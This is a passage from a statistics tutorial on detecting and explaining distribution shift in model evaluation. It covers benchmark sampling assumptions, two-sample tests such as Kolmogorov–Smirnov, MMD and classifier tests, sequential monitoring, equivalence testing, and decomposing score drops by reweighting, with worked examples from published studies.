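All these error bars assume a random draw at some level, but most benchmarks were not built that way. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) that test prompts are generally not a random sample from any real-world distribution of interest, and that the relevant distribution depends on the use. They also find that a model's results are correlated across prompts, partly because prompts have similar meanings or trigger the same common failures. Accounting for these correlations can change the rankings on major benchmarks. Clustering by visible groups, such as passages, may therefore still leave the error bars too narrow.

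*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used nothing else. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, or taking whatever data were readily available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the exam doesn't test how a model handles larger numbers. Adding more AIME questions would narrow the error bar but still leave larger numbers untested.

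Filtering can create a gap in scores between two tests even when their questions come from the same source. Suppose a model gets 84 of 100 questions right. Its developers review the 16 failures, find four badly worded questions and delete them. The score is now 84 out of 96, or 87.5%. They never reviewed the questions that the model got right, some of which may be just as badly worded. If a second test from the same source is left unfiltered, the same model will score about 3.5 points lower on it on average. An analyst could trace the gap to the deletions if the developers kept a record of them.

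One response to the objection is to treat the benchmark as the entire population. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) do this in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, for testers who can't ask every question. Their method selects some of the benchmark's questions and uses the results to estimate accuracy on all of them. This brings the problem close to the randomized case, because the tester controls how the questions are drawn. In their experiments, the method matched the precision of uniform random sampling with as few as one-fifth of the questions.

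*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) explains when each view is appropriate. The right target is a fixed benchmark when comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed bank of questions, and a super-population when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so a score on the fixed benchmark has no sampling noise. But on 100 new problems from the same source, the score would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast. An interval that pooled all the answers was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 they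 had used.

The fixed view doesn't help much with telling a shift from noise. If a model reliably solves 90 of 100 old questions and 84 of 100 new ones, the 6-point gap is an exact fact about the two lists, but deciding whether the lists came from different sources requires some assumption about how people put them together. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they took the most recent problems available instead of sampling them, and they call the super-population reading an idealization.

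The assumption can be weaker than the objection suggests. To compare an old test with a new one, the analyst only needs the two to be interchangeable, even if neither represents real-world use. They would be interchangeable if the same people had written both sets of questions by the same procedure and divided them arbitrarily. Benchmark developers can guarantee this by writing all the questions first and holding back a random half. The two halves then differ only by chance, so if a model later scores lower on the held-back half, any gap beyond sampling noise must come from something that happened after the division, such as the published half entering the training data.

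### A leaderboard reanalyzed

The paper on *evalci* shows what an analysis can do without information about individual questions. It uses the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report. Comparing every pair of models takes 36 tests, which at the 0.05 cut-off would produce 1.8 false alarms on average if all the models were equally good. The paper therefore uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.

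Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models are not significant after the correction: 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 1.3 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Each has an adjusted p-value of 0.065. These corrected results apply to the ranking as a whole. Someone who had planned to compare only one of these pairs would have called the gap significant, because a normal approximation without the correction gives p-values between about 0.017 and 0.029.

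Only the overall accuracies were public, so the paper reconstructed a list of right and wrong answers for each model and treated the answers as independent. It argues that a paired analysis would find at most three non-significant gaps, because all the models answered the same questions and pairing would make the comparison more precise. A paired analysis uses the difference between two models' scores on each question, so questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap, according to Miller's formula for paired differences.

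But the argument holds only if the questions are independent, which can't be checked from total scores. If related questions produced a design effect of 2, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B would fall from 3.5 standard errors to 2.4 in the unpaired analysis and would no longer be significant after correction. Nobody can tell from the published totals whether pairing or grouping would have the larger effect. Someone comparing one model's scores on an old and a new test also can't pair questions unless each new question is a variant of an old one.

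The table in Meta's report also doesn't show whether all nine scores came from the same testing set-up. If some came from the companies' own reports, different prompts or scoring rules could explain part of the gaps.

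## Second step: test whether the inputs differ by more than chance

Once the analyst knows how the data came about, she can compare the old and new inputs. She doesn't need correct answers for this, so she can do it the day the new data arrive. A significant result is evidence that the mix of inputs has changed, but not that the model now does worse.

She should make four choices, in this order, before she looks at any result:

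1. Pick a representation, meaning the numbers that stand for each input. These could be a few features such as length and topic, the coordinates that a neural network assigns to a text or image (an *embedding*), or the model's own outputs.
2. Pick a statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the two samples move apart.
3. Pick a null distribution, the range of values that the statistic takes by chance. It has to respect the sampling unit, so a permutation test about hospitals should shuffle whole hospitals.
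4. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter, and calculate how many records it takes to detect it.

The representation limits which changes the test can detect. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, point out that a representation with few numbers gives many inputs the same values, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves those values unchanged. They speculate that such shifts are very rare when nobody is trying to evade the test. If a neural network learns the representation by comparing the two samples, the analyst should run the test only on records the network did not learn from. Otherwise the network can learn chance differences between the samples, and the analyst will mistake them for a change.

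### Testing each feature separately

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement at a time. For each value z, the analyst works out the share of old records at or below z, F_old(z), and the share of new records at or below z, F_new(z). The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

In the first permutation example, the three old questions have 10, 12 and 17 words, and the three new ones have 15, 20 and 22. Two of the old questions have 12 words or fewer and none of the new ones do, so Z = 2/3. Six of the ten possible divisions give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the difference between averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses only the order of the lengths, not how far apart they are, which protects it against extreme values but reduces its power here.

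With larger samples of independent records, a formula replaces the list of divisions. For n old and m new records, the result is significant when Z exceeds about

√(½ ln(2/α)) · √(1/n + 1/m),

where α is the cut-off. At 0.05 the first factor is 1.36.

Testing 32 features at 0.05 each would often produce at least one false alarm. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off α by the number of features K and reports a change if the smallest p-value is below α/K. The correction is strict, but it holds however the features depend on one another. The table gives the smallest significant gap on any one feature. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one per pixel.

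| Features tested | 100 records a side | 1,000 a side | 10,000 a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.085 | 0.027 |
| 784 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |

Suppose 40% of the old questions and 45% of the new ones have fewer than 20 words, and the gap is no larger at any other cutoff. The distance is then 0.05. The same distance gives a p-value close to 1 with 100 questions a side, but with 10,000 a side, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a billion comparisons.

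If 0.05 is the smallest difference that matters, about 2,500 independent records a side are enough for 80% power when testing one feature, and about 4,300 when testing 32 features. If the records are grouped, with a design effect of 4, the single-feature test needs about 10,000 a side and a null distribution that accounts for the groups.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces sensitivity less than one might expect, since going from one feature to 784 raises the threshold for the test statistic by only about two-thirds. The bigger weakness of separate tests is that they miss changes that affect only how features combine.

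### One distance for all features

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. Gretton (2023), in *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing*, builds it up from simpler cases. If two distributions have different averages, comparing the averages is enough. If they have the same average but different spreads, the analyst can square every value and compare the averages of the squares. Distributions that agree on both may still differ in shape, and then she needs higher powers or other features. MMD compares the averages of infinitely many such features at once. She never has to list them, because a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, gives the same result directly. A common choice is

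k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old records) + (average similarity of two new records) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new record).

If the source hasn't changed, an old record and a new one are on average as similar as two old ones, and the terms cancel except for noise.

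With σ = 5 words, questions of 10 and 12 words have a similarity of 0.92, and questions of 10 and 22 words have 0.06. The average similarity is 0.635 within the old questions, 0.635 within the new ones and 0.490 between old and new, so MMD² = 0.635 + 0.635 − 2 × 0.490 = 0.29. Over the ten divisions of the six questions, the statistic ranges from −0.33 to 0.80 and averages exactly zero. (It can be negative because it leaves out each record's similarity to itself.) Two of the ten divisions reach 0.29 or more, so the p-value is 0.2, the same as in the test of averages.

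Real samples can be divided in too many ways to list, so the analyst shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. If she counts the real division as one of the shuffles, the false-alarm rate stays at or below the cut-off at any sample size. This guarantee again requires the records to be interchangeable when nothing has changed.

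If the width σ is far too small, no two different records count as similar, and if it is far too large, all of them do. Either way, every division looks much the same. A common default is the median distance between records in the pooled sample. Gretton notes that any width would work with enough data, but that the choice matters a great deal at realistic sample sizes, and that there may be no good width for images. He proposes learning the kernel instead. The analyst splits the data in half, uses one half to find the kernel that maximizes MMD² relative to its own standard deviation, and runs the test on the other half.

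A poor choice of distance can make a test fail even when there is plenty of evidence. In *High-dimensional two-sample testing*, Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026) drew 20 records from each of two normal distributions whose averages differed by half a standard deviation in every measurement. The power of a recent rank-based test dropped rapidly as the number of measurements rose to 2,048, even though each extra measurement added evidence. That test first matches the pooled records to random reference points so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. With many measurements, nearly every matching gives the same total, so the best one is close to arbitrary. The same test performed very well when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the reference points with two well-separated clusters, but it again detected almost nothing with a different pair of clusters.

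### Training a classifier to tell old from new

In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst labels every old record 0 and every new record 1, trains a classifier on half of each sample and tests it on the other halves. If the source hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary and the classifier will be right about half the time.

With 100 held-out records from each source, the number of correct guesses then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7. At the 0.05 cut-off she needs 113 correct out of 200, or 56.5%. Rabanser and colleagues use a two-sided test, which also counts accuracy far below 50% as evidence of a difference and raises the threshold to 115. With 20 held-out records in total, the one-sided test requires 15 correct, or 75%. With 20,000, it requires only 50.6%.

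Accuracy is easy to explain, but it wastes information. Suppose 10% of the new questions are in a language that never appeared before and the rest are unchanged. The best possible classifier labels those questions new and everything else old. It gets all 100 held-out old questions right and about 10 of the 100 new ones, or 110 out of 200, which is not significantly better than chance. But if nothing had changed, the chance that all ten questions it labeled new would come from the new sample is less than one in 1,000.

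Comparing the classifier's scores, which show how strongly it rates each record as "new", avoids some of this waste. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the two sources differed only in how two of ten measurements were correlated. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test records from each source, a test that used the scores detected the difference 46% of the time, compared with 30% for a test that counted correct guesses.

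The split also has to keep each sampling unit whole. If patients from one hospital appear in both halves, the classifier can learn to recognize that hospital and do well on its remaining patients. An analyst who wants to know whether hospitals in general have changed should put each hospital entirely in one half and judge the result by shuffling whole hospitals rather than individual patients.

### How often the tests detect a shift

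Rabanser and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They divided each collection at random, so that the parts differed only by chance, and then altered one part. They added noise of three strengths, rotated, moved and enlarged images, removed some or all images of one class, and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They applied most of these changes to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They tested between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered part, with a significance cut-off of 0.05.

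They also compared representations of the images, from raw pixels to compressed versions with 32 numbers per image. The best overall was the output of a classifier already trained to name the digit or object. The classifier gives ten probabilities per image, one for each class, and they applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each with the Bonferroni correction. MMD did best with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses images, left untrained with random weights. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

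| New images | Classifier's class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Untrained autoencoder, MMD | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with a strict correction for multiple testing performed about as well as MMD. This is convenient because anyone who has a classifier in use already has the representation. The classifier trained to tell old from new did badly with 100 images or fewer, probably because training it used half of them.

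The averages depend on the mix of shifts, because some shifts were much easier to detect than others. When every new image was a zero and some were also rotated or moved, the best method needed only 20 images to detect the shift every time. It detected the removal of images from one class 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs even with 10,000 images, not much above the 5% expected by chance. With 100 new images, it detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but 25% of those that affected one in ten. Each combination of shift and sample size had only five random splits, so small differences between methods mean little.

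In these experiments the investigators had created the shift themselves, so they knew it was there. CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected for models built on CIFAR-10, is a harder case. Nobody altered its images on purpose, and the two sets look alike to a casual viewer. Gretton reports that MMD with a learned kernel rejected the hypothesis of a common source in 75% of tests, when chance alone would give about 5%, so the images differ by more than sampling noise. But a quarter of the tests failed to detect the difference, so a single negative result would not have shown that the two sets were interchangeable.

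### When only a few new records exist

Learning a kernel or a classifier uses up part of the new sample, which is a serious problem if the sample has four records. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning only from the old sample, which it divides into three parts. It uses the first part to fit several functions that score records against what is normal in the old data. One function measures how far a record lies from the center of the old data, and others measure how far it is from its nearest neighbors or how sparse its surroundings are. The method uses the second part to estimate how much each score varies among ordinary records, and gives more weight to scores that are stable but still respond to small disturbances. To build the null distribution, it pools the third part with the new records, draws random subsets the size of the new sample, and checks how often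 they look as unusual as the new sample.

Two new records can therefore give a small p-value. If the third part holds 30 old records, the pool of 32 contains 496 pairs, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.002.

In one experiment, the new images were photographs that an attack had altered slightly to fool a particular neural network. The old sample had 100 images.

| New images | Power of LOTTERY | Power of the best other test |
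| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81% | 15% |
| 4 | 97% | 52% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |

This case was favorable because the representation came from the same network that the attack had targeted, which likely made the altered images stand out, and because every new image was altered. If only 10% of new images were altered, 81% of pairs of new images would contain none, and no test on two images could have more than about 23% power. The method also needs a large old sample. On simulated clusters of points with 50 new records, it had 8% power with 100 old records, slightly less than the best alternative. With 4,000 old records, it had 82% power, and the next best test had 23%.

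### Tests on text

Text usually enters a test as embeddings with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a quickly computed statistic for such data. It is the number of old records whose nearest neighbor in the pooled sample is also old. With 250 old and 250 new records and no change, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125.

An older test by Henze also counts the new records whose nearest neighbor is new, but it can fail when the new records are more spread out. If each record has many measurements, the nearest neighbor of both old and new records is then an old record. The count is 250 for the old records and 0 for the new ones, and the total of 250 is almost exactly what chance would give. Zakharov and colleagues found that Henze's test lost nearly all its power in this setting, while theirs beat every other test they tried.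 They only simulated new samples that were more spread out than the old ones. If the new sample were much tighter, most old records would have a new one as their nearest neighbor. The count of old records whose nearest neighbor is old would fall below 125, and a test that reacts only to high counts would miss the change.

They also applied the test to abstracts written by people and by the language model GPT-4. The test detected the difference reliably as the samples grew. However, its threshold came from a formula that holds for very large samples, and on real text the false-alarm rate could differ from 5%. Shuffling the labels of whole abstracts brought the rate back close to 5% without much loss of power. An analyst working with embeddings should therefore shuffle labels instead of relying on a formula, at least until she has checked the formula on two random halves of the old data.

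Shuffling doesn't help if the shuffled records aren't independent. In another experiment, Zakharov and colleagues treated each word fragment in a prompt and in the model's reply as a record, and used the statistic to spot replies that the prompt didn't support. Neighboring fragments depend heavily on each other, so a p-value from this data would be hard to defend. The statistic still ranked replies better than chance, with scores between 0.54 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The paper suggests shuffling blocks of text and leaves the theory for dependent fragments open.

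### Valid results from any trained network

A test that relies on a large neural network may seem untrustworthy because nobody can say how well the network has learned. English and colleagues prove that this affects power but not the false-alarm rate, provided that the analyst trains on one part of the data and tests on another. Once training ends, the network is a fixed rule that gives each held-out record a score. If both sources are the same and the records are independent, the held-out scores are interchangeable. The real difference between the two groups is then just one of R + 1 values, along with those from R random shuffles, and is equally likely to take any rank among them. The p-value is

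p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large)/(R + 1),

and it falls at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. A badly trained network gives useless scores, and the test will then miss real changes, but it won't raise extra false alarms.

Their own test adds random noise to the records and trains one network per source to remove it. It then scores each held-out record by how much better one network restores it than the other. In one experiment, the old sample consisted of handwritten threes, and 10% of the new sample were eights. With 200 training and 200 test images from each source, the best version of the test had 67% power, compared with 42% for the strongest rival and 8% for a classifier test that counts correct guesses. With 50 training and 50 test images from each source, the best version and the strongest rival both had 12% power.

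English and colleagues tried four versions of the test, and which one performed best depended on the data. On images of shoes, only one of the four beat the strongest competing test at every sample size. An analyst who ran all four and reported the lowest p-value could raise her false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 20%. She has to choose a version in advance or correct for running all four.

### Testing every day

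Monitoring a model in use creates the same problem over time. Suppose an analyst compares each day's inputs with the old data at the 0.05 cut-off, and the daily results are independent. If the input distribution never changes, her chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If she instead pools all the new data so far and retests daily, the chance grows more slowly but still ends up well above 5%.

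She could apply the Bonferroni correction across the 30 days, with a cut-off of 0.05/30 for each day's test. With 100 records in each sample, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold for one feature from 0.19 to 0.27. She would also have to know in advance how long the monitoring will last.

A *sequential test* lets her look at the results as often as she likes. Li and colleagues describe one by Lhéritier and Cazals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next record comes from the old archive or the new stream. Before seeing the result of the toss, a classifier trained on the earlier records looks at the new record and states a probability for each source. The analyst then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

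0.5/(the probability the classifier gave to the true source).

The total is multiplied by 0.625 if the classifier gave the true source a probability of 80%, and by 2.5 if it gave the true source 20%. She reports a change as soon as the total is 0.05 or less.

The procedure works like betting at fair odds. A gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each toss, splitting the stake between the two sources according to the classifier's probabilities. The gambler's fortune is then one divided by the running total. If the sources are identical, the record doesn't help predict the toss, so no strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The running total can therefore serve as a p-value at any moment.

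If the sources differ enough for the classifier to be right 80% of the time, and it assigns 80% probability to each guess, the total reaches the threshold for the 0.05 level after roughly 16 records on average. If it is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%, this takes roughly 150 records. These figures exclude the records needed to train the classifier. A change that starts late can also take longer to detect, because the gambler may have lost money on bad guesses before then and has to win it back.

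### Significant but trivial

With a million records in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold for one feature is 0.0019. A rise in the share of short questions from 40.0% to 40.3% would be statistically significant, but too small to matter to most people. Large companies often collect this many records in a day, and two days are never exactly alike, so a test comparing them would correctly report a difference almost every day.

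Rabanser and colleagues detected a small difference of this kind between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which most researchers treat as draws from one source. The images that differed most were often sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centered in the test set. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected cut-off of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is hard to notice by eye, and the team judged it harmless after checking the model's accuracy on the most unusual images.

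Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the images in the official sets are not independent draws from one distribution. Someone may have gathered the two sets differently, or the sets may contain different writers from the same population, each of whom contributed many digits in a personal style. In the second case, the test would be detecting ordinary variation between writers, because it treats each image as an independent draw. Only a record of who wrote each digit could distinguish between these explanations.

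To avoid overreacting to trivial differences, an analyst can report the size of the gap with a confidence interval and compare it with the smallest difference that matters, chosen before testing. A statistically significant gap of 0.3 percentage points then need not cause alarm if it falls below that threshold.

### Showing that nothing important has changed

An analyst who wants to claim that nothing important has changed needs an *equivalence test*, because a non-significant result from a test for a difference can't support that claim. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as some margin, so a significant result is evidence that the difference is smaller.

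For a single share or average, the usual equivalence test amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and 40% of the old questions and 41% of the new ones are short. With 100 questions a side, the interval runs from −10 to +12 points, so the difference isn't significant, but the analyst can't rule out an important one either. With 10,000 a side, the interval runs from −0.1 to +2.1, and she can say that any change is smaller than 5 points. If the true shares are equal, she needs about 1,650 questions a side for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion.

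She can apply a similar method to the whole distribution of a feature. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the cumulative shares in a sample of 10,000 independent records lie within 0.015 of the true ones at every value, with 97.5% confidence. The observed gap between two such samples is therefore at most 0.03 smaller than the true gap, with 95% confidence. If the observed Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.02, the true distance is below 0.05. That result passes the equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, but it is also significant in the ordinary test, whose threshold is 0.019. She can conclude that the inputs have changed, but by less than the amount that matters. With 100 records in each sample, the 0.03 allowance for sampling error grows to 0.30, so even two samples with identical distributions would not rule out a large shift.

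Passing an equivalence test on length is evidence only about length. The analyst can repeat the test for each feature she has reason to worry about and for the model's output probabilities, but no equivalence test can cover every possible difference, for the same reason that no test has good power against all of them.

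## Third step: find how much of a score gap the inputs explain

How much a change in the inputs affects the model's score depends on where the model makes its mistakes. Let a(x) be its accuracy on inputs of kind x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of that kind in the source and the target. If a(x) stays the same, the score changes by

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · a(x),

summed over all kinds of input. The sum is zero if the model is equally accurate on every kind, however much the mix changes. A classifier that handles dark photographs as well as bright ones loses nothing when a new camera darkens every picture, although almost any input test would detect the change.

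A shift that the tests miss can lower a score far more. Suppose one in ten new images is a kind the model always gets wrong, and a score of 90 falls to 81. With 100 new images, the tests by Rabanser and colleagues usually missed shifts that affected only a tenth of them. If a tax threshold changes while people keep asking the same questions, some correct answers change but the inputs don't, so an input test can't detect the change.

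### Reweighting the old results

If the analyst has correct answers for the source, she can predict the target score by giving each old record a weight. The weight is the *density ratio* w(x) = q(x)/p(x), or how many times more common that kind of input is in the target. The target score is then

Σ q(x) · a(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · a(x),

and the right-hand side is an average over source records, each multiplied by its weight. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits this method to Shimodaira. It works only if accuracy on each kind of input is the same in both settings, which pure covariate shift guarantees for a fixed model. Every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise p(x) is zero and there is no old record to weight.

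Take the earlier model that scores 90 on a source with 80% easy questions, getting 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Suppose the target is half easy. An easy record then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a hard one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The predicted target score is

0.8 × 0.625 × 95 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 70 = 82.5.

Real inputs rarely fall into two known kinds, but a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones can estimate the ratio. With equal numbers of each, an input the classifier rates 80% likely to be new is four times as common in the target, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method requires accurate probabilities, whereas a two-sample test only needs scores that differ between the groups. *Stratified Learning* (2021) describes other ways to estimate the ratio and warns that reweighted estimates can vary much more as the number of features grows.

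### What the weights cost

Reweighting makes the average less precise, because a few records with large weights can dominate it. If the records are independent and their scores sᵢ all have variance σ², the weighted average Σwᵢsᵢ/Σwᵢ has variance

σ² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².

An ordinary average of m records has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size* of the weights,

m = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

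With 1,000 source records in the example, 800 have a weight of 0.625 and 200 have a weight of 2.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640.

This figure is too high here, because the model's results vary more on hard questions, which have the larger weights. A direct calculation gives the prediction a standard error of

√(0.5² × 0.95 × 0.05/800 + 0.5² × 0.70 × 0.30/200),

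or 1.7 points, the same precision as about 520 records from the target. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports errors in both directions for a related problem, the reliability of prediction intervals. In three simulated shifts with the same effective sample size, the approximation was exact in one, while the actual variance was 12% higher in another and 27% lower in the third.

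Weighting loses the most precision when inputs that are common in the target are rare in the source. Suppose one kind of input makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, so its weight is 100. A source of 10,000 records then has an effective sample size of about 925, and ten records carry a tenth of the weight in the predicted score.

### The part that remains

Suppose the model scores 78 on the target instead of the predicted 82.5. This is 12 points below the source score. The change in the mix explains 7.5 of those points and leaves 4.5 unexplained.

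Chance could still account for the remainder. With 400 independent target records, the observed score has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/400), or 2.1 points, so the remainder is about two standard errors. With 100 records, it is about one. These figures assume an exact prediction. If the prediction comes from only 1,000 source records, its standard error of 1.7 points also has to be included.

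| Target records | Remainder in standard errors, exact prediction | Remainder in standard errors, prediction from 1,000 source records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 2.6 |

With 400 target records, the remainder is significant at the usual cut-off only if the source is large. These figures assume that the target's mix is half easy. If the analyst estimated the mix from a small sample, the prediction is even less certain.

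The remainder is the part of the gap that the features in the analysis don't explain, so it can be too large to be due to chance even if the correct answers haven't changed. For example, the target's hard questions may be harder than the source's. The inputs then still explain the gap, but the labels "easy" and "hard" are too coarse to show it.

### Comparing only what both settings share

Reweighting fails when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. If every source record describes someone under 25, the analyst can't know how well the model would have done on 50-year-olds in the source. If the model does badly on 50-year-olds in the target, the cause could be their age or a change in the relation between inputs and answers, and the analyst can't tell which from the data.

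Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two settings only on inputs that they have in common. They define a hypothetical *shared distribution* of inputs,

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

which gives an input a large share only if it is common in both settings. The decomposition then goes from the source score to the target score in three steps. It first changes the inputs from the source mix to the shared mix, then changes the relation between inputs and answers, and finally changes the inputs from the shared mix to the target mix.

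In the example, 68% of the questions in the shared mix are easy. Suppose the model's accuracy in the target is 92% on easy questions and 64% on hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 78% when half the questions are easy.

| Inputs | Relation to answers | Score | Fall from the row above | A large fall suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Source | 90.0 | | |
| Shared | Source | 87.1 | 2.9 | More of the hard inputs that both settings contain |
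| Shared | Target | 83.1 | 4.0 | A changed relation between inputs and answers |
| Target | Target | 78.0 | 5.1 | Poor results on inputs that are rare or absent in the source |

If the first fall is the largest, reweighting the training data may be enough. A large second fall calls for new labels or additional features, and a large third fall calls for more data on the unfamiliar inputs.

The changed relation accounts for 4.0 points here but 4.5 in the simpler calculation. Accuracy fell by 3 points on easy questions and 6 on hard ones, so the average fall depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. It is 3.6 points on the source mix, 4.0 on the shared mix and 4.5 on the target mix. All three figures are correct, and an analyst who reports one should say which mix it uses.

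To estimate the two middle scores, she trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that input x came from the target. With equal numbers of records from each setting, a source record gets the weight π(x) and a target record gets 1 − π(x), so records that could easily have come from the other setting count most. If the numbers are unequal, she divides both weights by

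(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)),

where α is the target's share of all the records. (The summary of the algorithm in the paper misprints α as the source's share. The definition in the main text is correct.)

With equal numbers, no weight can exceed 1, so the comparison loses little precision. In the example, 1,000 source records have an effective sample size of about 920 for the shared mix, compared with 640 for the target mix. However, inputs that are rare in either setting get little weight in the middle comparison, so any harm they do to the target score is counted in the third fall.

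Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created three differences between source and target, so they knew what the answer should be. The table gives each fall in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets.

| Created difference | More of the hard shared inputs | Changed relation | Rare or absent inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
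| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the data | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Source limited to people aged 25 or under | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Source with too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |

In each case, the largest fall is in the expected column. The remedies also raised accuracy. Adding education to the first model took it from 61% to 70% in Maryland, and reweighting the training data in the third case took it from 69% to 80% in the general population.

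The result depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues also compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images. Both lost a little over 7 points on images from later years. A changed relation between inputs and correct answers explained none of the loss for the network with standard training, but 5.3 points for the network trained to give old and new images similar internal features. Both analyses used the same images and correct answers, but each described the images by its own network's features.

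Bootstrap standard errors, which come from repeating the analysis on resampled records, show which falls exceed sampling noise. If the records come in groups, the analyst should resample whole groups. The method can't help if the two settings have no inputs in common, and it applies only to scores that are averages over records.

### How often the relation changes

The prediction of 82.5 assumed pure covariate shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how well that assumption fits tabular data. The paper introduces WhyShift, a benchmark built from five datasets of census and traffic records, and tests 22 methods in more than 86,000 model configurations. Most of the shifts are between places, such as two states.

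Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to the 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a changed relation explained more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) The table shows some of the shifts they examined in detail.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
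| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (created by resampling) | 11.2 | 0% |

An analyst who assumed pure covariate shift for Puerto Rico would have used reweighting to predict a fall of roughly 1 point, when the actual fall was 10. For tabular data from a new place, she should treat the reweighted score as optimistic until she has checked it against some correct answers from there. The source scores are also a poor guide to which model will do best in the new place. Across model configurations, source accuracy explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for younger and older Californians, but only 4% for road accidents in California and Oregon.

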